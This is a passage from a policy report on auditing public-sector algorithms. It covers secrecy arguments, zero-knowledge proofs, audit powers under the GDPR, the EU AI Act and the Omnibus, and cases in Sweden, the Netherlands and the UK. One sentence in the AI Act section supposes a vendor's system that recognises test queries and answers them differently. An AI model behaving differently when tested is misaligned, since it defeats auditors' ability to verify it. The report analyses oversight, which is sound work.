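Agencies that refuse an outside check tend to say that the files contain personal data, that the software is a company's trade secret, or that people who know the rule will game it. Rotterdam cited personal data and gaming to the journalists, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency cited gaming. Each reason is sometimes sound but seldom justifies refusing every kind of access.

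*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "verification dilemma" for a choice between disclosing more than a check requires and disclosing nothing. The paper argues that zero-knowledge proofs can remove the dilemma in some cases, and that in others there is no good reason for secrecy.

### Personal data

Welfare files can contain details of debts, illnesses and relationships, and deleting the names doesn't make them anonymous. Suppose the invented city released a file on its 2,000 claimants that gave only their sex, year of birth, neighbourhood and the result of any investigation. With 50 birth years and 20 neighbourhoods, there are 2 × 50 × 20 = 2,000 possible combinations. If claimants were spread across these at random, about 37 per cent would be the only person in their combination, and a neighbour who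 knew their year of birth could look up their result. Rotterdam's model used 315 variables, and a file with that many would probably single out far more people.

Many checks don't need such a file. An auditor who reads contracts and lists of staff with access learns little about claimants, and testing a model with invented applicants exposes nobody. Comparing outcomes between groups requires real records, but the auditor may need only totals from them, as in Amsterdam. An auditor working in a secure room can see the records but can't take them away.

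Totals can still expose someone if a tester asks for enough of them. Suppose the city reports that 12 single mothers in a neighbourhood had errors in their claims, and then that the number is 11 without those born in 1987. If only one single mother there was born in 1987, the two totals reveal that her claim had an error. Bamberger and colleagues warn of a similar leak when someone proves many facts about the same secret data.

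The city could withhold totals for small groups, or add a small random number to each total. In a group of 1,000 people, changing a count by 3 moves the rate by only 0.3 percentage points. But outsiders could no longer check the figures by adding them up. Bamberger and colleagues suggest the agency could prove it had calculated the altered totals from committed records by an approved method.

### Trade secrets and contracts

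A vendor may want to protect its code, the model's parameters and sometimes its training data. An in-depth audit can expose all of these. Black-box testing reveals only the model's answers, although a tester who collects enough of them could build an imitation of the model. A proof system such as ZKAudit reveals the model's general structure but not its weights.

In the United States, a vendor's contract can keep a system out of public view. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, cites a study of 157 uses of AI in federal agencies. Nearly half came from commercial vendors or partnerships with companies. The federal freedom-of-information law covers only records that an agency "controls", and a vendor that licenses software to an agency often keeps control of the source code. Governments sometimes also promise vendors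 not to treat the tools as ordinary public records. Even when an agency controls the code, the vendor can argue that the code is a trade secret, which the law exempts.

An agency may have no good reason to keep its code secret, as a case in New York shows. The city's medical examiner developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes, and began using it in criminal cases in 2011. The office called the program "proprietary" and refused to give defence lawyers the source code or even a working copy of the program to test. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the office had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code and ordered it to show the code to the defence under a protective order, which limits what recipients may do with it.

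A defence expert then found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without telling the user. The expert argued that someone must have added it after the tests and official approval the courts had relied on. Bamberger and colleagues say this may have thrown thousands of cases into disarray.

The protective order gave only narrow access, but that was enough to expose the function. Bamberger and colleagues have doubts about protective orders and secure rooms, because people can break the rules and a business rival can't unlearn what it has seen. This is less of a worry with a public auditor, who doesn't sell software, than with a consultant who may later work for a competitor.

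Agencies could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on access before they buy. The Knight Institute essay proposes that laws limit agencies' ability to sign contracts that get around public-records rules. Agencies could also consider openness when comparing bids, and require vendors to share information about how their tools work. The essay argues that such terms are unlikely to discourage vendors from developing new tools, because many of them sell mainly to governments. This is convincing for a maker of welfare or police software, but less so for a company whose language model has many other customers.

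Under a 2019 Idaho law, the builders and users of algorithms that assess defendants before trial can't use trade secrecy to withhold evidence from a party to a criminal case.

### Gaming a known rule

The risk that people will game a rule is a reason not to publish it, but it doesn't justify withholding the rule from an auditor who will keep it confidential. Even publishing a rule does harm only if people can change the facts it uses. People can't change their age, but if a model counts missed appointments, a fraudster can lower his score by attending every one while his claim remains dishonest.

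Some rules are easy to evade. Bamberger and colleagues describe how the IRS, the US tax agency, used keywords such as "tea party" to select applications for tax-exempt status for closer review. Any group that knew the keywords could have chosen a different name. But the public had good reason to want the selection checked. According to a press report they cite, the IRS gave extra scrutiny to all the conservative groups that applied between mid-2010 and mid-2012, and to fewer than a third of the progressive ones.

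They propose a procedure that would keep the selection program secret:

1. A review board publishes a test that every selection program must pass. It might set criteria for keywords, or run the program on sample cases to look for bias.
2. With each selection, the tax service supplies a zero-knowledge proof that a program which had passed the test made the decision.

The procedure depends heavily on the board, because a poor choice of sample cases could let a biased program pass.

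Agencies can also apply the argument about gaming too broadly. The Swedish agency wouldn't tell the journalists whether it had trained its models on random samples, and it is hard to see how a parent could use the answer to cheat. Error rates by group are also of little use to a fraudster, since few people would change their level of education to avoid a benefit check.

Secrecy can also make rules harder to follow. The US Federal Reserve tests each year whether banks could survive a financial crisis, and keeps details of the tests secret so that banks can't work around them. Congress's audit office warned that this secrecy could make it harder for banks to comply.

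An agency can make gaming the model less rewarding by choosing some cases to investigate at random. If the invented city chose 50 of its 450 yearly investigations this way, every claimant would have at least a 2.5 per cent chance of being investigated, however much they knew about the model. The random cases would also provide the outcome data that auditors need.

### What a proof could miss

Bamberger and colleagues explain how a proof could have helped with a program like New York's, if there had been a good reason to keep it secret. A regulator approves a program and adds a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the regulator can produce. In each case, the prosecution proves that a program with a valid signature produced the result from the DNA data. The court never sees the program, but the prosecution couldn't produce a valid proof if someone had altered the program after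 approval.

The regulator would first have to decide which changes need a new approval. If the signature covers every detail, even moving the program to a new computer may require one, but if it covers too little, an important change could be made without approval. Bamberger and colleagues consider it an advantage that the regulator would have to make this decision openly. In New York, employees of the medical examiner's office apparently decided for themselves which changes needed approval.

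A proof also establishes only what someone chose in advance to check. The defence expert in New York found the function by examining the code. If the approved version had already contained that function, every proof would have been valid and the function might have stayed hidden. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that limiting disclosure can prevent such chance discoveries. They add that if proofs are easy to produce, secrecy could become excessive, because people might offer a proof instead of releasing the information.

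The Knight Institute essay's more basic objection to the approach of Kroll and colleagues is that even if people know an agency followed its rules, they still have no say in whether it should use the system. The same is true of secure rooms and confidential audits, which inform only a few experts. These narrower forms of access are useful when an agency has a sound reason for secrecy, but when it has none, it should publish the information.

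### Testing for ethnic bias

Protecting personal data can make it harder to test for discrimination. To compare false positive rates between ethnic groups, an auditor has to know each person's ethnicity. An agency that doesn't record ethnicity prevents its officials from misusing the information, but may also never find out that its system disadvantages a minority. Bamberger and colleagues raise the same problem for American lenders, who are barred from using certain characteristics in their decisions. If lenders also stopped collecting this information, it would be much harder to study whether their rules disadvantage some groups.

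Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined how seven agencies, including the police, the tax agency and the Social Insurance Agency, try to prevent ethnic discrimination in their decisions. All were well prepared to handle complaints, but they seldom looked for discrimination themselves, partly because they weren't sure which methods data protection law allowed. Complaints won't reliably reveal discrimination, because people often can't tell that an agency has discriminated against them. No complaint to the Equality Ombudsman about ethnic discrimination in decisions had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies.

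Riksrevisionen suggests comparing outcomes for people with origins in different countries, then looking for the reasons behind any gaps. Some agencies have also used surveys, interviews and observation. Country of birth is an imperfect substitute for ethnicity. Swedish discrimination law covers skin colour as well as national and ethnic origin, but the official category of "foreign background" leaves out anyone born in Sweden with at least one parent born there.

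An auditor could guess people's ethnicity from their names, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. The invented city flags 15 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and the groups are the same size. Suppose the guesses are right for 80 per cent of people in each group, and the mistakes have nothing to do with whom the city flags. The people whom the auditor puts in group B are then a mixture of both groups:

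flag rate in guessed group B = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%

flag rate in guessed group A = 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%

The auditor would find a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 15. She could correct for this if she knew how accurate the guesses were, but she would need some people's real ethnicity to measure that.

A separate body can also hold the sensitive data and return only totals, as the Dutch statistics office did for the audit of student grants. That way, the officials who make decisions never see a person's origin.

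The Swedish government accepted in August 2026 that more had to be done. It wrote in its reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026), that uncertainty about methods must not stop agencies from preventing discrimination. It told the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies look for risks of discrimination, including those from AI, and to consult the data protection authority. The final report is due by 1 March 2028, so agencies may wait some time for clear advice.

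### What the checks cost

Public audits mainly take up staff time. Riksrevisionen opened its file on the seven agencies in 2025 and finished the report on 31 March 2026. The report names three staff members who handled the final stage, though others may have worked on it earlier. The audit examined how the agencies worked. It did not test whether discrimination occurred, because that would have required much more data.

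Agencies also spend staff time gathering documents, giving interviews and responding to the auditors' first ratings.

For journalists, getting the data can take longer than analysing it. It took years in Rotterdam and Sweden but little time in Amsterdam, so much of the time an audit takes is due to agencies' refusals rather than testing. The Knight Institute essay notes critics' argument that wealthy private parties have an advantage when access depends on going to court. Companies make the overwhelming majority of requests under American freedom of information law.

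Outcome data can be burdensome to collect even when an agency cooperates. Suppose the invented city investigates 200 randomly chosen claimants so that an auditor can estimate error rates. This would take up 44 per cent of its investigators' yearly capacity. Since 15 per cent of all claimants have errors in their claims, about 170 of the 200 would be investigated despite having made no errors. Lighter checks would reduce the burden but might miss errors.

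The published costs of cryptographic proofs are mostly for computing, which ranged from under a dollar to thousands of dollars per audit with ZKAudit. An agency would also have to pay engineers to translate its system into equations, keep its keys safe and make sure its records were correct. The cost over several years is unknown, since no public body appears to have adopted cryptographic proofs for its decisions. Bamberger and colleagues think it natural for the party with the secret, whether agency or contractor, to produce the proof.

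### Agencies' and auditors' specialists

All of this work requires specialists, and agencies and auditors compete for the same people. For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions, twelve audit offices examined how well their governments were prepared for AI. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and covered more than 92 questions, though some offices couldn't get answers to all of them. All nine countries that answered the relevant question reported a shortage of AI experts in industry, and seven reported a shortage of researchers.

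The parallel audit also found weaknesses in how governments evaluate their systems. Some 56 per cent of the governments that answered had no mechanism for assessing the results of AI projects. Of the six governments that named the indicators they used, five measured productivity or the use of resources, but only two measured accuracy. When there is no evaluation to check, an auditor has to produce the evidence herself, which takes more time and skill than reading a test report.

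These figures describe governments and national labour markets, not audit offices. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which draws on consultations with 15 public audit institutions, lists limited technical expertise among their main difficulties. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports that 87 per cent of these institutions offered staff training on AI, and the same share had at least one AI tool in use.

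But the OECD study covers auditors' own use of AI, for example to search procurement records for anomalies. Someone who can use such a tool may not be able to test another agency's model for bias, so the figures give only a rough idea of whether audit offices could carry out more technical audits.

Each instrument also needs different specialists. Auditors with experience of IT controls can do much of a document-based audit, but running or retraining a model takes data scientists. Black-box testing needs people who understand statistics and know how the agency's records were created. The agency or its vendor does most of the technical work for cryptographic proofs. Anyone can run the software that checks a proof, but an expert has to confirm that the equations describe the right rule.

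### The three instruments compared

| | In-depth audit | Black-box testing | Cryptographic verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Documents and staff, and often code, the model and records | The running system, or records of decisions and outcomes | Published commitments and proofs |
| Personal data | The auditor may see case files | None with invented cases; totals or individual records for tests of outcomes | Hidden, but repeated results may reveal individuals |
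| Trade secrets | The auditor may see code and parameters | Little, unless many queries allow someone to imitate the model | Usually only the model's general structure |
| Risk of gaming | Low if the auditor keeps the rule confidential | Usually low | Low while the rule stays secret |
| Main cost | Skilled staff time | Obtaining records and investigating random cases | Building the proof system and keeping reliable records |
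| Who bears it | The audit office and the audited body | Journalists, researchers or regulators; the audited body; people chosen for random checks | The audited body or its vendor |

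## Who has the legal power to audit government algorithms?

Amsterdam chose to show journalists its welfare model, but Sweden's Social Insurance Agency chose to withhold its own. Without a legal right to the evidence, an auditor depends on the agency's goodwill. Söderlund's (2025) doctoral thesis on European Union law, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, finds that EU rules give individuals some rights to information about AI systems but give oversight bodies far more. She argues that how much those bodies achieve depends on their independence, resources and commitment to enforcing the law.

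### Audit offices and data protection authorities

A supreme audit institution usually has the broadest right of access. The Lima Declaration, which the world's audit offices adopted in 1977, calls for access to all records on financial management. The declaration doesn't bind governments, so the power comes from national law. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 entitles the head of the National Audit Office to any document reasonably needed to study how well a department uses its money. In the United States, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can sue an agency that withholds records.

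These mandates cover public spending and administration in general, so they apply whether a system uses machine learning or a few handwritten rules. But the British Act doesn't let auditors question the merits of a policy. They could report that a risk-scoring model finds few errors, but not that the government is wrong to score people at all. A right to documents also doesn't help when the documents don't exist, as the Netherlands Court of Audit discovered when it asked how the passport-photo software worked.

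Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a data protection authority demand any information it needs from an organisation that handles personal data, audit the organisation, and enter its premises to examine the equipment. The same powers apply to a contractor that handles the data for an agency, which helps when a vendor holds the model. Article 58 sets no special condition for source code. The authority can also order the organisation to stop using the data. Each country may decide whether its authority can fine public bodies. The Swedish authority has used its powers to examine the Social Insurance Agency's model.

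A data protection authority can therefore examine a system in more depth than almost any other outsider, but only if the system handles personal data. A separate EU directive covers the police and leaves more of the detail to national law.

### What the AI Act lets authorities see

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds powers specific to AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public bodies use in education, welfare, policing and migration. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. A city that commissions a model and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

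Many government algorithms fall outside the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which probably excludes the Dutch rule engine Avola and several of the nine systems that the Court of Audit examined in 2022. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

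Each country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, a name that comes from product safety law. *Article 74* sets out what they can obtain from the provider of a high-risk system, and in what order:

1. The provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its task. This can include remote access through a technical connection.
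2. The authority carries out whatever tests and checks it can with that material.
3. If these prove insufficient, or the authority has exhausted them, it can make a reasoned request for the source code. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

An audit office or data protection authority can start with the code, but a market surveillance authority must explain why the data and documents weren't enough before it can see the code. It must also keep what it learns confidential.

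Article 74 doesn't specifically mention trained models, though Rotterdam's code was of limited use to the journalists without one. To get a model, an authority would probably have to use its general powers under product safety law, which include access to software embedded in a product.

Those general powers also include buying products under a false identity and taking them apart. Article 74 allows authorities to use this power remotely, which could help against a company that recognises test queries and answers them differently. The power would be less useful against the invented city, because it doesn't sell its welfare model.

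The data protection authority or a similarly independent body must be the market surveillance authority for AI used in policing, migration and the courts. Each country can choose the authority for welfare systems. Supervision must not interfere with judges' decisions in court.

### Equality bodies and other defenders of rights

Under *Article 77* of the AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents the Act requires if they need them for their work, even if they don't supervise AI. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government guide, lists ombudsman offices and authorities for equal treatment, child protection and employee protection among these bodies.

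In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how rights bodies get the documents. It amended the AI Act before most of the Act's high-risk rules had started to apply. A rights body must now send its request to the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents without undue delay and, where necessary, get them from the provider or deployer.

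Suppose an equality body suspects that the invented city's model wrongly flags too many people in group B. It asks the market surveillance authority for the city's documents, which report accuracy for all claimants together but not for each group. Under *Article 77*, which the European Commission has published online, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests if the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The article does not give the equality body a right to the source code.

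EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital-rights groups, argues that having to go through another authority could cause delays and weaken independent oversight, especially of policing and migration. The European Union states in the new law's preamble that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question an organisation directly. This answers the objection for a data protection authority, which can rely on the GDPR, but it helps a small ombudsman's office with no investigative powers of its own much less.

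The Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models, such as a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying language model. The exceptions include systems that police and border authorities provide. The Office can inspect the company's premises, appoint outside auditors, and order the company to explain the system and give access to it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

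If a city uses such a chatbot, the AI Office supervises the company while a national authority supervises the city. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The national authority has to assist the Office when it needs access to a public authority's data or AI system.

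### What public bodies must assess and register

Under the EU AI Act, most high-risk government systems will not need an outside audit before launch. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need approval from an independent assessor. For other listed uses, such as a welfare model, the provider checks its own compliance.

Public bodies have a separate duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a legal summary of the Act. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, whom it could affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. The body must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, so the authority has them to examine even if nobody complains.

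The Omnibus lets public bodies cite their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers the same point. This avoids duplicate work, but EDRi notes that data protection assessments tend to concentrate on data security. Such an assessment could describe in detail how the invented city encrypts its files without covering what happens to a claimant whose payments stop during an investigation.

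Public bodies also have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirm that most of it is public. Each entry must summarise the rights assessment and, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*, any data protection impact assessment. But under the registration rules, which the Commission reproduces in *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a secure section that the public can't see.

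A provider can declare that a system intended for a sensitive area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, so it should not cover a model like Rotterdam's. The Commission had proposed that providers using the exemption no longer have to register. The final Omnibus kept registration, but the public entry no longer includes the provider's summary of its reasons or the list of countries where it offers the system. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether that condition applies.

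Another change could make testing for bias easier. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They can use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. EDRi fears that this will make using sensitive data in AI routine.

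The permission helps agencies more than their auditors, because it does not let anyone else access the data. An auditor relying on it could at most ask the agency for totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The permission also creates no new duty to look for bias.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The authorities' powers under Articles 74 and 77 have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the duties that would give them most of their material:

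| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Authorities' powers of access |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as welfare, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, therefore, a market surveillance authority can demand a welfare model's documentation, but the Act does not yet require anyone to write it. Registration will probably have little effect on government systems during that time either. The registration rules were not postponed, but they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

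If the invented city introduces its model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until August 2030, the last date in the table, to comply. If it waits until January 2028, it has to comply from the first day. EDRi warns that the delay gives providers an incentive to launch early. It is unclear whether retraining a model every year on new files counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, the city could replace every number in its model and still have until August 2030 to comply.

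The European Union said it delayed the new duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Until they apply, the GDPR and the audit offices' mandates remain the main routes to an in-depth audit in Europe.

### Explanations and source code for citizens

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 gives individuals the right to an explanation when a public body uses an algorithm to make a decision about them. They can ask how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where the data came from, how much weight each factor had in their case, and what operations the system carried out. The body must answer in terms they can understand, but may withhold secrets protected by law.

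When an agency explains its own system, it chooses what to reveal, and nobody outside can check that the account is accurate. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, criticised an early draft of the AI Act for treating explanation as a substitute for disclosure. They want the underlying information released so that experts and journalists can examine it on the public's behalf.

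The French Act partly answers this objection because it also treats source code as an administrative document, which anyone can request. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published code it had obtained for older versions of a model that the family benefits fund used to select claimants for checks. The model was a logistic regression and the code included its weights, so readers could see which circumstances raised a claimant's score. The fund refused to release the current version. Universities also have an exemption for the algorithms they use to rank applicants, although the Constitutional Council ruled in 2020 that they must publish their criteria after each admission round.

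The Council had also ruled in 2018 that an agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval, because the agency would be unable to explain the result. This prevents agencies from using some kinds of machine learning, however accurate, to make fully automated decisions.

Elsewhere in the EU, people can use the GDPR to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of her credit score. It held that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation and that she was entitled to learn which of her data the company had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could also help. If the company claimed a trade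 secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

Journalists and campaigners usually have to rely on freedom-of-information law. In Spain, the Civio foundation spent seven years trying to obtain the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio demanded the code because evidence from outside the system showed that the program turned away people who were entitled to the discount. The government argued that releasing the code would endanger intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025.

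### Proving a fault in court

Courts can order a public body to produce evidence, but someone first has to bring a case and persuade a judge that the evidence matters. A parent in Gothenburg, Sweden, found this hard to do after the city used an algorithm to allocate school places in 2020. The algorithm measured distance in a straight line, ignoring the wide river that runs through the city. Some children were given places at schools on the opposite bank, which looked close on the map but could be a long journey away.

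Charlotta Kronblad, a legal scholar whose own child was affected, challenged the placements in court. The court expected her to prove that the system was at fault, but she didn't have the code, and she lost. The city's auditors, who later examined the system, had an advantage over her because Swedish law obliges municipal boards and staff to give auditors the information they need.

Anyone with a list of the placements could have found this simple fault through black-box testing, by comparing straight-line distances with walking routes. But a parent normally knows only where her own child was placed, and one long journey does not show how the city placed other children. If the court had required the city to explain its method, Kronblad would not have needed to reconstruct it.

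Other courts have been more willing to hold the public body responsible for its system. Houston's school district scored its teachers with a company's secret program and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' case to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district later settled.

In a 2020 British case, the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition cameras. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, and the police had not established whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that the company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not release the police from their own duty to check for bias. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

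Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, want to make this kind of scrutiny routine in the United Kingdom. From a register kept by the charity Public Law Project, they count at least 55 automated systems that the government has used. They argue that neither Parliament nor the courts are well equipped to examine such systems.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose making algorithm audits part of the duty of candour, which already requires public bodies to be open with the court when someone challenges the lawfulness of their decisions. Judges would then know how the system works and what data it is based on. In a case like Gothenburg's, the public body would have to supply the evidence that the parent lacked.

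The duty would apply only after someone sued, and people who don't know that an algorithm affected them are unlikely to sue. The proposal would therefore also require an impact assessment while the government is designing a system, or before it buys one.

### Canada and the United States

Canada relies mainly on the government's instructions to its own departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including a review by experts. Departments must also test their data and models for unintended bias before launch.

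The directive requires a department to keep the right to access and test a system's components when it buys the system, and the right to let outsiders audit them. This prevents a vendor from using its contract to keep the system secret, but an agency can still refuse access itself, as New York's medical examiner did.

In November 2025 Canada also published a register of AI systems across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry describes the system, including its purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. About 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, mainly to make the government more efficient.

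Das and colleagues found that the entries described the technology much more fully than how officials worked with it. They rarely explained how much freedom officials had to disagree with a system, what training they received or how they dealt with uncertain results. These omissions make the systems look like reliable tools instead of parts of decisions that people might want to challenge. The study examined only how departments described their systems, not how well the systems work. A register like this is still useful to auditors and journalists because it tells them which systems exist, so they can request the files.

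In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, setting new rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. Agencies must assess the impact of such a system, test it before use, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. If an agency has no access to the vendor's code, model or data, it must do black-box testing itself, for example by sending the system queries and studying the answers.

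Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the impact assessment, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements. Agencies also publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The memorandum does not require an outside audit, so scrutiny from outside the agency depends on Congress's auditors, the courts and freedom-of-information requests.

### Which instruments the laws recognise

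| Law or rule | In-depth audit | Black-box testing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit offices' mandates | Permitted; the auditor decides how deep to go | Permitted |
| GDPR, data protection authorities | Permitted, including access to equipment | Permitted |
| AI Act, market surveillance authorities | Permitted in stages, with source code last | Permitted |
| AI Act, rights bodies | Documents only, through another authority | Permitted on request, if documents are insufficient |
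| French Act of 2016 | Source code on request, with exceptions | Not mentioned |
| Canadian directive | Departments must keep the right to allow it | Departments must test for bias |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Internal review required | Required of agencies that lack access to the system |

The table has no column for cryptographic verification because none of these laws gives it a role. A provider might still be able to use it under the AI Act. A market surveillance authority can obtain source code only if checks based on data and documents are insufficient, so a provider could offer a cryptographic proof of its model's error rates and argue that the authority does not need the code. The authority would have good reason to be cautious if the provider had known the test data in advance.

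EU law recognises some of the components of cryptographic verification in other settings. Under its rules on electronic identification, a time stamp from an approved service is presumed to show the correct time and to prove that the data have not changed since. If an agency obtained such a stamp for a commitment to its rule, anyone who claimed the agency had backdated the commitment would have to prove it. A 2024 amendment encourages countries to use zero-knowledge proofs in digital identity wallets, so that people can show, for example, that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

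Neither provision gives legal effect to a proof that an agency followed its own rule. A court could still consider such a proof as ordinary evidence, but would probably need an expert to explain what it covered.

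## Do governments act on audit findings?

A data protection authority can order an agency to stop using personal data in a system. Audit offices and journalists mostly have to publish their findings and hope that a minister, a parliament or the agency acts on them. Adverse findings about government algorithms have had quite different results in Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

### Sweden: a model withdrawn without a ruling

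In 2018 the Swedish supervisory body ISF concluded that the Social Insurance Agency's model for parental benefit did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the analysis, designed its own fairness check and kept the model. A data protection officer who had worked for the agency gave another warning in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. The officer believed the agency had no legal basis for profiling people and was breaking the GDPR.

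On 27 November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet published their analysis of the model's disparities, and Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the model immediately. The agency replied that the system complied fully with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it, whether or not they were flagged. It added that an appeals court had upheld its right to keep the details secret.

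The journalists used data that ISF already held, but their article helped prompt an inquiry by the data protection authority, IMY, which can reprimand an agency, order it to make changes and sometimes fine it. IMY opened the inquiry on 19 June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), which cites the article. IMY asked which personal data the agency used to select parents for checks, how many people this affected, and whether the agency had carried out a data protection impact assessment. It planned to ask more precise questions about lawfulness later.

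On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, which would be about six weeks after the inquiry began. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the activity it had meant to examine had ended. It did not rule on whether the model had been lawful.

The agency gave a reason other than the inquiry for withdrawing the model. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency said it had done so to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it data on absences and it expected these to be fairly accurate. This second reason is plausible, since the agency has little need for a model to detect a false claim if an employer's records show that the parent was at work that day.

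The first reason is harder to assess. An older government system would probably have until August 2030 to meet the Act's high-risk duties, so the agency did not have to act that summer to meet them. The Act also bans "social scoring" systems, but David Nolan of Amnesty International had said that the ban's vague wording made it difficult to tell whether this system was one.

IMY closed the case without ruling on whether the system was legal. The agency under investigation had introduced the system in 2013, and the parents it wrongly flagged have no official finding to rely on. Other Swedish agencies with similar models didn't learn what the law allows. The case suggests that an agency can avoid a ruling by switching off its system before the regulator decides.

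### The Netherlands: a prompt minister and two reluctant agencies

The Dutch government reacted much faster. After six of nine algorithms failed the 2022 audit, the state secretary for digitisation immediately promised to work with the agencies on the faults. She wanted to tell the lower house about any further measures before its summer recess.

The police and the migration service were less cooperative. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their responses "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. It wanted the responsible minister to ask both organisations to deal with the risks.

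The Court did not want agencies to simply switch off their algorithms. It pointed to the Social Insurance Bank, which had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. When an agency does this, its staff do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Evidence of what the agencies fixed comes mainly from the Court's own staff. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that privacy became a higher priority after the audits and that organisations made "significant leaps" in documenting how they process data. The Court's framework also became the basis for further guidelines in the public and private sectors. But their article doesn't list which faults the agencies fixed in the nine algorithms. It also mentions one organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty data protection impact assessments.

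In 2026, the police's iTrechter system had the same gaps on privacy and bias that their crime-forecasting system had in 2022. The police may well have fixed the earlier system, but they had not applied the lesson to iTrechter.

Documentation improved most, which is also unsurprising. The Court judges agencies largely by their documents, and an agency can write a missing assessment fairly quickly. Collecting data on outcomes, which the police lacked for iTrechter, takes more work.

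### The United Kingdom: disparities published, model kept

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran the model and found the disparities itself. DWP gives new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, a repayable advance while they wait for their first regular payment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent online claims for these advances in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP introduced several controls, including a machine-learning model that picks out risky requests for a caseworker to approve or decline.

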